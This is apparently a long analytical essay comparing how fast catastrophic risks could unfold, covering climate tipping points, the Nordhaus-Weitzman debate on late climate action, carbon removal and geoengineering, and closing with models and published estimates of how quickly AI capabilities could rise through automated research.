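Knowing how much heat people can survive makes it easier to judge a warming of 3°C or 4°C. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber proposed a limit in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (2010). They used wet-bulb temperature, which is measured with a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. It reflects both heat and humidity, so it indicates how well sweating can cool the body. People lose heat through their skin, which is at about 35°C. If the wet-bulb temperature stays above that for several hours, even a healthy person resting in the shade with plenty of water will overheat and eventually die.

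Sherwood and Huber found that some regions would begin to cross this limit at about 7°C of global warming. At 11–12°C, the affected regions would include the areas where most people now live.

The 35°C limit is probably too high. Daniel Vecellio and colleagues (2022) put healthy young adults in a heat chamber and found that in humid air their core temperature began to climb steadily at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31°C. Reaching that point doesn't mean death, but older people and outdoor workers would be in danger sooner. Many people already die in heat well below either limit. Anderson reports a UNEP projection that more than five billion people will face at least a month of extreme heat every year by 2050.

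Even 11–12°C of warming, though, would not be enough to cause human extinction. Most people would live in places where being outdoors was sometimes lethal, but a large minority would not, and some of those who did could move or shelter in cooled buildings. The table extends recent rates of warming in a straight line from 2025.

| Rate per decade | Warming in 2100 | Year when warming reaches 11°C |
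|---|---|---|
| 0.27°C | 3.4°C | About 2380 |
| 0.35°C | 4.0°C | About 2300 |
| 0.40°C | 4.4°C | About 2265 |

These dates aren't forecasts, and the later ones almost certainly can't happen this way because the fuel would run out. The UNEP executive summary republished on the blog Desdemona Despair as *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) estimates that five more years of current carbon dioxide emissions would add about 0.1°C of warming. At that rate, carbon dioxide alone would take almost 500 years to bring warming to 11°C, which would require burning about 5 trillion tonnes of carbon. Halstead's highest estimate of the recoverable supply is 3 trillion tonnes.

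Could the planet get there by a shortcut?

### Faster steps within the slow trend

Roe and Bauman's model assumes that feedbacks stay constant as the planet warms. They cite a survey of about a dozen studies in which feedbacks changed only slightly with temperature, so the assumption is reasonable for gradual change. It would fail at a tipping point, where part of the climate system begins a self-sustaining change.

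The most alarming possibility is the loss of stratocumulus, the low sheets of cloud that cover large areas of subtropical ocean and reflect much of the sunlight that reaches them. The cloud tops radiate heat upwards, and the cooled air sinks and stirs the layer below, bringing up moisture from the sea that sustains the clouds. More carbon dioxide and water vapour overhead weaken this cooling. In *Possible climate transitions from breakup of stratocumulus decks under greenhouse warming* (2019), Tapio Schneider, Colleen Kaul and Kyle Pressel simulated a small patch of cloud in fine detail. When carbon dioxide rose above about 1,200 parts per million, the clouds broke up and the dark ocean absorbed the sunlight. In the simulation, this added about 8°C of global warming to what the carbon dioxide had already caused. The clouds re-formed only after the concentration had dropped well below 1,200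 parts per million.

Halstead describes the extra warming from cloud loss as arriving over years to decades, on top of about 5°C. The total of 13°C would exceed the 11–12°C that Sherwood and Huber estimate would push most of the present population past the heat limit. Of these steps, only cloud loss could cause that much warming within a lifetime. The warming might take longer, because the ocean warms much more slowly than clouds can disappear. Halstead thought hundreds of millions of people could plausibly die, leaving the survivors in an extreme greenhouse climate that would last for millennia.

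Carbon dioxide is at about 425 parts per million, and at an increase of 3 parts per million a year it would take more than 250 years to reach the threshold of 1,200. People would probably have to burn at least 2 trillion tonnes of carbon to get there, and there might not be enough fuel for that. The threshold is uncertain, however, because the simulation covered a tiny area and represented the rest of the atmosphere very simply.

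*Recent global temperature surge intensified by record-low planetary albedo* (Goessling, Rackow and Jung, 2025) linked part of the exceptional warmth of 2023 to a decline in low cloud, especially over the northern mid-latitudes and the tropics. Cleaner air, natural variability and warming itself could each have contributed to the decline. If warming caused much of it, climate sensitivity may be towards the high end of the estimated range, though the decline isn't evidence that the large cloud sheets are about to break up.

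The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and returns south at depth. Warming and fresh meltwater make the surface water lighter, so less of it sinks. *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (David Armstrong McKay and colleagues, 2022) puts the threshold for a collapse of the circulation at about 4°C of global warming, with a range of 1.4°C to 8°C. It estimates that a collapse would take about 50 years, but possibly as few as 15 or as many as 300.

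Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether the Atlantic overturning circulation could collapse. In *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, Jonathan Baker and colleagues examined 34 climate models under extreme greenhouse gas and meltwater conditions. The circulation weakened but never stopped entirely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept pulling deep water to the surface. In *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse in CMIP6 projections*, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues used simulations that run beyond 2100. The northern part of the circulation became extremely weak in every high-emission simulation and in some with lower emissions. The deep mixing that sustains it failed first, often within this century. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a collapse, since a feeble circulation could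 survive in both sets of results, though it would do little to help farmers.

Halstead, writing before those studies, reported a 1–5% chance of collapse at 4°C and thought the models probably understated it. A collapse would make the lands around the North Atlantic colder and drier and would probably weaken the Indian and West African monsoons, which could cause famine among people who depend on the rains. A smaller change could come faster. Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated that mixing in the seas south of Greenland could fail within about a decade, perhaps at less than 2°C of warming, cooling the surrounding region. Neither event would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The overturning circulation moves heat between regions, so parts of the south would warm as the north cooled.

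**West Antarctic ice.** Much of this ice sheet rests on ground that is below sea level and slopes downwards inland. Warm ocean water melts the ice at its edge, and as the edge retreats into deeper water it exposes a thicker face of ice, which flows out faster. Armstrong McKay and colleagues put the threshold for irreversible loss between 1°C and 3°C of warming, so the world may already have passed it. Anderson reports UNEP's warning that parts of the sheet may have crossed such thresholds. Chris Stokes and colleagues argue in *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets* (2025) that even present temperatures, if they last, will probably commit the world to several metres of sea-level rise over the coming centuries.

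The West Antarctic ice sheet has one of the lowest warming thresholds for collapse, but the resulting harm would be among the slowest to arrive. Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated that a full collapse would take about 2,000 years, and at least 500. Halstead considered a much faster case, in which the sea rises by about 5 metres in a century. That is 5 centimetres a year, roughly ten times the current rate, and it would probably flood many of the world's largest cities, though people would still have time to move away.

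**Halted geoengineering.** An interrupted attempt to cool the planet could also cause rapid warming. A government might one day spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to mask several degrees of warming. If a war or another disaster stopped the spraying and nobody restarted it, most of the masked warming would return within a decade or two. The ocean would delay this warming less than might be expected, because its surface layer responds within years to a large, sudden change. The damage would also come when the disaster had left people least able to cope.

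### Famine and war

The faster ways warming could cause mass death involve human institutions such as the grain trade. In the summer of 2010, heat and drought cut Russia's grain harvest by more than a third, and the government banned wheat exports that August. World wheat prices rose by more than half within about two months. Other countries still had grain to sell, but if several major regions lost their crops in the same year, importing countries could face shortages within a season. World cereal stocks equal roughly 30% of a year's consumption, and China holds a large share of them.

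Slow warming can cause sudden disasters, much as slow strain in rock causes earthquakes. An onset of "decades to centuries" is therefore accurate for the temperature but not for the disasters that warming makes more likely. People have decades to notice that harvest failures are becoming more likely and to build up stocks or develop tougher crops, but they may have only a few months to respond once they learn which harvest has failed.

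In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues made the best-known case for taking such routes seriously. They argued that researchers had neglected the worst outcomes and had studied warming above 3°C too little relative to its probability. Climate change had contributed to past mass extinctions and to the collapse of some past societies. In their view, it could set off other disasters, such as wars and epidemics, or weaken many systems at once so that they failed together. It could also leave humanity less able to recover from an unrelated disaster, such as a nuclear war.

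In one example from Kemp and colleagues, which assumes fairly high emissions and rapid population growth, about 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million when they wrote. Those places would include parts of two nuclear-armed states. Kemp and colleagues proposed studying how harms spread from one system to another but did not estimate the probability of extinction. Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr and Justin Ritchie replied in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022) that scenarios with implausibly high emissions were already overrepresented in climate research.

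Halstead agrees that the link between climate and war between states has received little study, but rates the danger as low. In the most plausible route, warming damages agriculture, which contributes to a civil war that draws in other states. Researchers on civil conflict agree that climate has so far been a much weaker cause than poverty or weak government, though they disagree about the future. Halstead finds it hard to see how warming could drive a war between the United States and Russia or China. Halstead considers conflict between India and Pakistan, or India and China, more plausible, but thinks other causes are much more important even there.

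The estimated risk depends partly on whether one considers a single chain of events or many. If a chain has four steps, each with a 10% chance of following from the last, the chance of completing it is 1 in 10,000. Twenty separate chains like this would raise the risk to about 1 in 500. The steps may also become more likely together, because a government facing food shortages might be worse at handling both protests and foreign crises. If that raised the chance of every step to 30%, the chance of completing a single chain would be about 1 in 120. Kemp and colleagues give good reasons to expect such links, but they don't show how strong the links are. Halstead's method at least makes each judgement visible, although it could miss a chain that nobody thought to include.

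Food is a good test of the two views. Anderson reports a UNEP finding that food production could fall by 14% by 2050 under high emissions, putting tens to hundreds of millions of people at risk of malnutrition. Halstead expected average food consumption per person to rise even with 4°C of warming. Both could be right if the 14% is a loss relative to a world without further warming, since better farming could outweigh it. Averages also hide bad years, and one terrible harvest may bring down a government even if the next ten are good.

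A nuclear war would be the fastest of these disasters, with most of the destruction over in hours. Smoke from burning cities could then block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production due to climate disruption from nuclear war soot injection* (2022) that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Most would starve within about two years. In their model, billions survive even the larger war, so extinction would require something else to go wrong.

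It's hard to say how much of the danger of nuclear war is due to climate change. Suppose the chance of a major nuclear war is 0.5% a year and warming raises it to 0.6%. Over 75 years, the chance would rise from 31% to 36%. These numbers are only an illustration, but an extra five percentage points of risk would be a serious harm, and the catastrophe would arrive as quickly as a war does. Most of the danger would exist without warming, and preventing the war would remove it even if temperatures kept rising.

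The table compares these processes. Its last column gives a judgement about each process acting alone.

| Process | Trigger | Time from trigger to severe harm | Could it plausibly cause extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual warming on current policies | Continued emissions; about 2.8°C by 2100 | Decades to centuries | No |
| Burning all recoverable fossil fuel | Very high emissions for a century or more | A century or more | Very unlikely; cooler regions remain |
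| Loss of low clouds | About 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide | Years to decades, perhaps longer | Very unlikely, but the hardest direct route to dismiss |
| Collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation | About 4°C; possibly 1.4°C to 8°C | About 15 to 300 years | No |
| West Antarctic ice loss | 1°C to 3°C | Centuries to millennia; about a century in the fastest case | No |
| Sudden end to geoengineering | War or other disaster that stops the spraying | A decade or two | Very unlikely without a second catastrophe |
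| Harvest failure in several regions | Extreme weather in one season | Months | No; it could contribute to a war |
| Nuclear war that warming helps to cause | Political crisis, perhaps after a food shortage | Hours for the war, about two years for the famine | Unlikely; billions survive in current models |

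## Checking whether late climate action would still work

A threat that unfolds over a century gives people repeated chances to stop it only if stopping it late still works. Late action works against smog, because the air clears within weeks once a city cleans up its power stations. A ten-year delay means ten more years of bad air, but the city can still have clean air afterward. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, accumulates, and the economists William Nordhaus and Martin Weitzman argued for several years about whether that rules out waiting.

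### Nordhaus and Weitzman

Economists usually judge a climate policy by adding up its costs and benefits, each weighted by its probability. Under Weitzman's "dismal theorem", this method can fail if the probability of ever-worse disasters shrinks too slowly compared with the harm they would do (a "fat-tailed" distribution). In his model the expected loss becomes infinite, so society should pay almost anything to reduce the risk slightly. Weitzman did not take the infinity literally, but he thought it showed that rare catastrophes could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

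Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, answered that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. According to *Learning and Climate Feedbacks* (Kelly and Tan, 2013), he objected partly because he expected severe climate change to be evident in the data within 50 years, early enough to bring greenhouse gas concentrations down. *Once In A Centillion Years*, a summary of his article in Chicago Policy Review, describes him as optimistic that people will learn in time to avoid the worst outcomes.

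Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, published in the same journal issue, agreed that "wait and see" would be sensible for a pollutant like sulphur dioxide, which leaves the atmosphere quickly. For carbon dioxide, he relied on *Irreversible climate change due to carbon dioxide emissions* (2009), in which Susan Solomon and colleagues calculated what would happen if all emissions suddenly stopped. He drew a rule of thumb from their results that about 70% of the excess over the pre-industrial level of 280 parts per million would remain after 100 years, and about 40% after 1,000 years. If emissions stopped when the concentration peaked at 800 parts per million, an excess of 520, it would still be about 650 after a century. After a millennium it would be about 500, which is well above today's level.

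Two years earlier, *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman 2009) had given lower figures from another source, with 35% of the carbon dioxide left after a century and 20% after a thousand years. Most of the difference probably comes from their different starting points. The 2009 figures start when a tonne of carbon dioxide is released, while the 2011 figures start at the peak, by which time the oceans and plants have already absorbed much of the earlier carbon and the rest leaves more slowly.

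The chance of extreme warming depends heavily on how high greenhouse gas concentrations peak. Weitzman's fat-tailed distribution gives a 0.8% chance of an eventual 10°C of warming if greenhouse gases settle at the equivalent of 500 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and a 4.8% chance at 800. Both chances are probably too high, because the range for climate sensitivity has since narrowed. But a thinner tail makes the ratio between them larger, so the peak still matters even if one rejects Weitzman's distribution. Weitzman also accepted that the most catastrophic outcomes would probably never happen.

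In the 2009 paper he called relying on later correction "an article of faith". He doubted that anyone could detect a clear enough signal in the climate in time, or that governments could shut down emissions quickly once they had it.

In *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, the philosopher Corey Dethier argues that Weitzman and Nordhaus disagreed mainly about method. Both accepted that nobody can put a precise probability on the worst outcomes. Weitzman wanted economists to include them anyway, while Nordhaus preferred to use the best current estimates and revise policy as surprises came in. Nordhaus's approach is reasonable for most policies, but it assumes that a late revision will work, so it can't be evidence that waiting is safe.

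### How quickly a planner could learn

Kelly and Tan built a model to measure how fast the evidence would arrive. An imaginary planner controls the world's emissions and investment but doesn't know the climate sensitivity. Temperatures follow a simple rule:

warming this year = b × warming last year + 0.97 × D + weather

D is the number of times greenhouse gases have doubled since pre-industrial times. The weather term is random, with a typical size of 0.11°C. If D stays at 1, warming settles at 0.97 ÷ (1 − b). The planner's initial best guess for b is 0.65, which gives a climate sensitivity of about 2.8°C. If b were 0.9, the sensitivity would be 9.7°C.

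The planner starts in 2005 with a bell curve of possible values for b and updates it every year by Bayes' rule, which shifts belief towards the values that best predicted the latest temperature. If the planet has already warmed by 1.2°C, a planner who believes b is 0.65 and one who believes it is 0.77 (a sensitivity a little over 4°C) will make predictions for the next year that differ by 0.14°C. Weather can easily hide that difference in a single year, but averaging over ten years reduces the noise to about 0.03°C, which makes the difference clear. Ordinary years can therefore give the planner evidence against an extreme climate before any disaster happens.

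Kelly and Tan define the dangerous tail as any sensitivity at least 1.5°C above the planner's current best estimate. At the start, the tail begins at 4.26°C and has a probability of about 17%. They then count the years until the planner can be 99.9% confident that the true value lies outside the tail.

| True climate sensitivity | Years until the planner rejects the tail |
|---|---|
| 2°C | About 5 |
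| 2.8°C | About 7 |
| 5°C | About 16 |
| So high that the tail begins at 10°C | Almost 50 |
| Average, weighted by the planner's initial beliefs | About 17 |

The average is a little uncertain even within the paper, at 14.6 years in Kelly and Tan's detailed results and 24.4 when they add a layer of ocean that warms slowly. Working out the sensitivity to within 5% takes about 80 years on average, but they find that this remaining uncertainty hardly affects the best policy.

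The planner learns most slowly in the most dangerous worlds. When b is close to 1, a tiny change in b greatly changes the eventual warming, so the planner needs far more data to tell a very bad climate from a worse one. The planner thinks these worlds are unlikely, so they barely affect the average, but they are the ones that matter when assessing the risk of existential catastrophe.

Kelly and Tan also calculated how much the prospect of learning should change policy today. They compared planners who are unsure of the climate sensitivity with one who knows it for certain. An unsure planner who will never learn more starts with emissions 38% below those of the certain planner, as insurance against the tail. An unsure planner who expects to learn starts 19% below. Kelly and Tan conclude that Nordhaus was right that mid-course corrections are possible. Their result still supports making a large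 early cut rather than waiting for more data.

### Acting on what the data show

Kelly and Tan's planner acts in the same year that the evidence arrives. If the true sensitivity is 5°C, a planner who knew this from the start would cut emissions by 52% immediately and by 72% in the long run. A planner who has to learn the sensitivity gets within about 1% of those emissions in 17 years. Nothing like this has happened in practice, and global emissions are still growing. In his Nobel lecture, published in The Nobel Prizes (2022), Nordhaus said that humans were "clearly failing, so far, to address climate change". Adding a response time of 30 years turns the planner's 17 years into 47, and the 50 years in the most dangerous case into 80.

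Real scientists have also learned more slowly than the planner. If the true sensitivity is 2.8°C, the planner's probability of a value above 4.26°C falls to 0.02% by 2015. In 2021, as Dethier notes, the upper end of the IPCC's "very likely" range was still 5°C, and the panel had less confidence in that limit than in the lower one. The IPCC could use evidence from ancient climates and studies of clouds as well as thermometer readings, but it also had to deal with problems the model leaves out, such as the unknown amount of cooling from air pollution.

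Three of the model's settings make late action look better than it should. Excess greenhouse gases disappear at a constant 0.83% a year, so 43% would remain a century after emissions stopped and almost none after a thousand years, whereas Weitzman's figures were 70% and 40%. The planner can therefore undo a mistake that would last for millennia in the real atmosphere, which was the point in dispute. The planner also discounts future welfare by about 5% a year, so welfare a century from now counts for less than 1% as much as welfare today. When Kelly and Tan lower the rate to 3%, learning reduces the insurance by a quarter instead of half. Finally, their damage formula cuts output by about 26% at 10°C of warming, so warming can make people in the model poorer but can't drive them extinct.

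Kelly and Tan acknowledge that they left out tipping points, and that learning would help less if the planner couldn't correct an early mistake. Cutting emissions too early can also be hard to reverse, since money spent on an unnecessary power station can't be recovered. Fisher and Le (2014), in *Reflections on Climate Policy*, write that bad investments last for years or decades, while climate change lasts for centuries or millennia.

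Nordhaus had long recommended a modest carbon tax at first and deeper cuts later. By 2017 he was calling for stronger, more immediate action, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why a climate economist is giving carbon's 'social cost' a second look*.

### When emissions reach zero

Weitzman also argued that late action might fail because heat is building up in the oceans, but this part of his argument now looks weaker. The ocean's delay would bring more warming if carbon dioxide stayed at its peak level. But when emissions stop, the concentration falls, as his own figures show, and the weaker greenhouse effect roughly cancels the delayed warming. Andrew MacDougall and colleagues compared 18 models in *Is there warming in the pipeline?* (2020). Fifty years after carbon dioxide emissions stopped, the temperature had changed by an average of −0.07°C, with individual models ranging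 from −0.36°C to +0.29°C.

So the temperature roughly levels off, but Solomon and colleagues found that it would not fall significantly for at least a thousand years.

The warming from carbon dioxide depends mainly on the total amount people have ever emitted. *Cumulative carbon as a policy framework for achieving climate stabilization* (Matthews, Solomon and Pierrehumbert, 2012) proposed basing climate policy on that total instead of on a target concentration. Ten more years of current carbon dioxide emissions add about 0.2°C, which will last for many centuries, but action after those ten years can still prevent the next 0.2°C. In this respect, slow warming does offer repeated chances to act, although there is less warming left to prevent each time.

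That stops being true if there is a threshold that the world must not cross. The table gives the latest year in which a phase-out could begin and still keep warming below various thresholds. It assumes that warming, now about 1.4°C, continues at a steady rate until the phase-out begins, that emissions then fall in a straight line to zero over 30 years, and that warming slows in proportion to emissions and stops when they reach zero. The phase-out adds as much warming as 15 years at the earlier, steady rate.

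| Threshold | Latest start at 0.27°C per decade | Latest start at 0.40°C per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 2034 | Now |
| 3°C | 2071 | 2052 |
| 4°C | 2108 | 2077 |
| 6°C | 2182 | 2127 |

Nordhaus's 50 years, counted from 2011, end in 2061. Waiting until then would be far too late for a threshold of 2°C but early enough for 4°C or more. For 3°C, it would depend on the rate of warming. These dates are rough. Phasing out fossil fuels would also remove polluting particles that cool the planet, and if this added half a degree of warming, every date in the middle column would come almost 20 years earlier. Deep cuts in methane, which mostly breaks down within a couple of decades, would make the dates later. Warming may also level off less reliably if sensitivity is very high, because the ocean would be delaying more of it.

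A late phase-out could probably prevent the temperatures that might conceivably threaten everybody. It would be much less likely to save the West Antarctic ice sheet, whose threshold the world may already have passed.

### Overshoot and carbon removal

In what climate scientists call an overshoot, warming exceeds a target and later falls back to it. UNEP now sees no realistic way to meet the 1.5°C target without an overshoot. To bring the temperature down, people would have to take more carbon dioxide out of the air than they put in, for example by growing forests or by capturing the gas with machines and burying it.

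Lowering the global temperature by 0.1°C requires a net removal of about 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (2024), by Stephen Smith and colleagues, estimates that humans remove about 2.2 billion tonnes a year, nearly all of it through forests. Newer methods such as capture machines account for about 1.3 million tonnes of that. At the total rate of 2.2 billion tonnes a year, and with emissions already at zero, cooling the planet by 0.1°C would take a century. Cooling it by 1°C in a century would require ten times as much removal.

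Removal can't undo everything either. The oceans and soils release some of their carbon as the concentration in the air falls, and that carbon has to be removed too. *General circulation and global heat transport in a quadrupling CO2 pulse experiment* (2022) discusses two further obstacles: the Southern Ocean retains its extra heat for a long time, and the Atlantic overturning circulation may show hysteresis. Hysteresis means that the circulation's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions, so returning carbon dioxide to its old level might not restore it.

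In *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (2024), Carl-Friedrich Schleussner and colleagues argued that the world should prepare the capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in case warming turns out worse than expected, but they warned that this might not be achievable. Removal at that scale would be the correction Nordhaus hoped for, but it would take generations, and someone would have to start building the industry long before anyone knew it was needed.

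### Cooling the planet with particles

Solar geoengineering, the spraying of reflective particles, could work much faster. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect: after Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, the planet cooled by about half a degree within roughly a year. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs in the first 15 years of deployment* (2018) that a programme to halve the rate of warming would cost an average of about $2.25 billion a year in its first 15 years. Many countries could afford that alone, although they would first have to design and build suitable aircraft.

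Weitzman made an exception for this technique in 2009 because he thought it might still lower the temperature if a disaster were discovered too late to do much else. But he warned that geoengineering had fat-tailed problems of its own. The technique would leave the carbon dioxide in place, so the oceans would keep acidifying, and it could shift rainfall away from people who depend on it. It would also make climate sensitivity harder to measure, because scientists would have to separate the effect of the particles from that of the greenhouse gases.

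Reflective particles sprayed into the stratosphere fall out within a year or two, while carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Unless people removed the carbon dioxide, they would have to keep spraying for as long as they wanted the cooling. If a programme masking 2°C of warming stopped suddenly and most of that warming returned within 20 years, temperatures would rise by almost 1°C per decade, more than three times the present rate, and people would lose the long warning time that climate change otherwise allows.

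In *Double Catastrophe* (2013), Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra described the worst version of this, in which a war or pandemic ends the spraying. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine replied to such worries in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (2018), arguing that governments would have some months to restart before much warming returned, and that several countries could keep spare equipment ready. They added that people who wanted to stop for good could do it gradually.

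Spare equipment would protect against an accident or a single government's change of mind, so a sudden stop to geoengineering would probably require something that disables every capable country for years. The risk in any one year is small, but a 0.1% annual chance, for example, would add up to 26% over 300 years. Geoengineering therefore makes most sense as a temporary measure for a few decades while people cut emissions and build up carbon removal. If it permanently replaced those efforts, later generations could not safely switch it off.

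### Damage that weakens the response

So far we have assumed that people acting late would be as capable as people acting early. *Derailment risk* (Laybourn, Evans and Dyke, 2023) questions this. It defines derailment risk as the danger that the effects of environmental change will disrupt efforts to stop that change.

Their argument concerns "work", by which they mean the labour, money, materials and attention that a society can spend on cutting emissions, adapting and restoring nature. Damage from warming uses some of it up. Extreme heat makes workers less productive, for example, and poor harvests can lead governments to ban food exports, which spreads the shortage to other countries. Migration and inequality may then strengthen nationalist politicians who have little interest in international climate agreements. A government coping with repeated emergencies may have nothing left to address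 their cause, so more emergencies follow in the next decade.

Laybourn and colleagues note that the opposite could also happen. Floods and heatwaves can increase support for climate policy. Cheap clean technology wins political support, which brings funding for more of it, and once electric cars cost no more than petrol cars, the switch can speed up by itself. They found too little research to say whether damage strengthens or weakens political support overall. Their model is a diagram of influences without numbers, so it doesn't show how likely derailment is.

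However, small changes in the chance of failure from one attempt to the next would matter. If each of ten independent attempts has a 50% chance of failure, the chance that all ten fail is about 1 in 1,000. If the chance of failure starts at 50% and rises by five percentage points with each attempt, the chance that all ten fail is about 1 in 30. If it falls by five points each time, the chance is less than 1 in 2 million.

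The usual reply to derailment is that people in the future will be much richer. Weitzman attributes a version of this reply to Nordhaus, who argued that the economic growth that causes severe warming would also provide more output to offset it. Under the standard damage formula that Nordhaus used, 10°C of warming reduces world output by only 19%. Weitzman calculates that if the economy grows by 2% a year for two centuries, output by this formula will be 55 times today's without the warming and 44 times today's with it. People that rich could presumably afford sea walls and a great deal of carbon removal.

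Weitzman didn't believe the 19%. He fairly noted that Nordhaus had meant the formula for modest warming, not such high temperatures. The formula also assumes that money can largely make up for a hotter planet, which may be true where air conditioning is enough but is much less true of harm to health or lost species. Another weakness is that the calculation subtracts the damage from final output but assumes warming doesn't slow growth. If warming cut growth from 2% to 1% a year, output after two centuries would be only about seven times today's. The world would still be rich on average by present standards, but some countries could be too poor or unstable to cooperate with anyone.

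One of the stronger arguments that late climate action would still work is that clean technology gets cheaper. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that the cost of electricity from large new solar plants fell by about 85% between 2010 and 2020, so a government that waited through that decade could then cut far more emissions for the same money. But solar panels became cheap largely because Germany, Japan and others had subsidised them while they were expensive, and manufacturers learned from filling the orders. The price would have fallen much more slowly if every government had waited.

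## Estimating how quickly AI capabilities could rise

Climate scientists can rule out some kinds of sudden warming because they know how slowly the ocean takes up heat. Nobody has found a comparable limit on how fast software can improve. Estimates of the speed of an AI takeoff therefore rely on theories about how research works and on a few years of measurements, many of them from inside AI companies.

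### What "slow" means for AI

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far outdo any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century. He didn't say how long the explosion would last, and he didn't address the possibility that improvements may become harder to find even as machines get better at finding them.

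In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom proposed that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the skilled effort going into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. He called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. Many researchers would now call a six-month takeoff fast, though it would be moderate by Bostrom's definition.

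A "slow" AI takeoff could still take only a few years. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, whereas the world economy normally grows by about 3% a year and takes more than two decades to double. Both doublings could be complete five years after the first begins. In that time, a country phasing out fossil fuels evenly over 30 years would cut its emissions by a sixth. An expert's forecast of a slow takeoff is therefore hard to interpret unless it includes a number of years.

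Christiano's kind of slow takeoff would be hard to miss, because weaker AI systems would transform the economy before the strongest ones arrived. But economic output measures AI capabilities only indirectly. A system could far exceed human ability inside one company while the world's output barely changed, and the economic definition would not capture this. Popular usage is even vaguer. The introduction to *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026) uses "fast takeoff" and "FOOM" for the same event and does not specify its duration.

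### How AI could speed up AI research

The usual argument for a fast takeoff is that software can improve quickly. Software here means the algorithms, data and training methods that determine how capable an AI system a developer can get from a given number of chips. A chip factory takes years to build, but a company can adopt a better training method almost at once.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, and the number of chips stays fixed. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research, the total amount that anyone has ever done, doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then has two effects. It doubles the AI research workforce, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. It also uses up the easier discoveries, so the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did. Dividing the extra work by the larger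 workforce gives the length of each doubling relative to the one before:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is exactly 1, the larger workforce makes up for the harder problems and progress continues at a steady pace. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take six months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
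|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | About 29 months | About 148 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | About 3 weeks | About 26 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | About 8 days | About 20 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. They take more than twelve years if r is 0.8 and just over two years if r is 1.5, so estimates of r that differ only modestly imply very different amounts of time to respond.

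When r is above 1, the early doublings take most of that time. At r = 1.5, the first five doublings take about 20 months and the last five take a little over six. People who wait to act until the acceleration is obvious would already have used up most of their time.

The length of the first doubling also matters, though people arguing about r tend to overlook it. If it took one month instead of six, ten doublings would take ten months at r = 1 and about 25 months at r = 0.8. At r = 1, AI could become about a thousand times as efficient within a year without any increase in the rate of progress.

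For any r above 1, the model predicts infinitely many doublings in a finite time (about 29 months at r = 1.5), which can't happen, so r must eventually fall. Nobody knows how many doublings separate human-level AI from AI far beyond human ability, and ten is just a convenient number to calculate with.

### Published estimates of r

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that r might exceed 1. They compared past growth in software efficiency with the growth in research effort behind it. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. They allowed for a jump in speed when research first becomes fully automated, and let r fall as software approaches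 its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, in less than a year, and about a 20% chance that they would produce more than ten years of progress in that time.

That range for r produces very different timelines. In the simpler model above, with a first doubling of six months, ten doublings take 15 months if r is 3.6 and a little over three years if r is 1.2. If r is 0.4, they take about 9,000 years, so in practice progress stalls after the first few. The 60% is a considered guess, and someone with a slightly different view of r could reasonably give a much higher or lower figure.

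Past data can't easily settle the matter, because researchers and computing power have increased together. Some improvements to algorithms help very little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. If part of the past gain came from using such methods at ever larger scales, that part would disappear once the number of chips stopped growing, and the true r would be lower than the historical one. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that this counts against an explosion but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that companies measure progress every few months, which is too short a time for the scale of training to change much. He wants them to publish the data that would show whether he is right.

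### Computing power and experiments

AI researchers usually have to train a model to test an idea. A company with ten times as many researchers but the same number of chips would not make discoveries ten times as fast, because most of the researchers would be waiting to run experiments.

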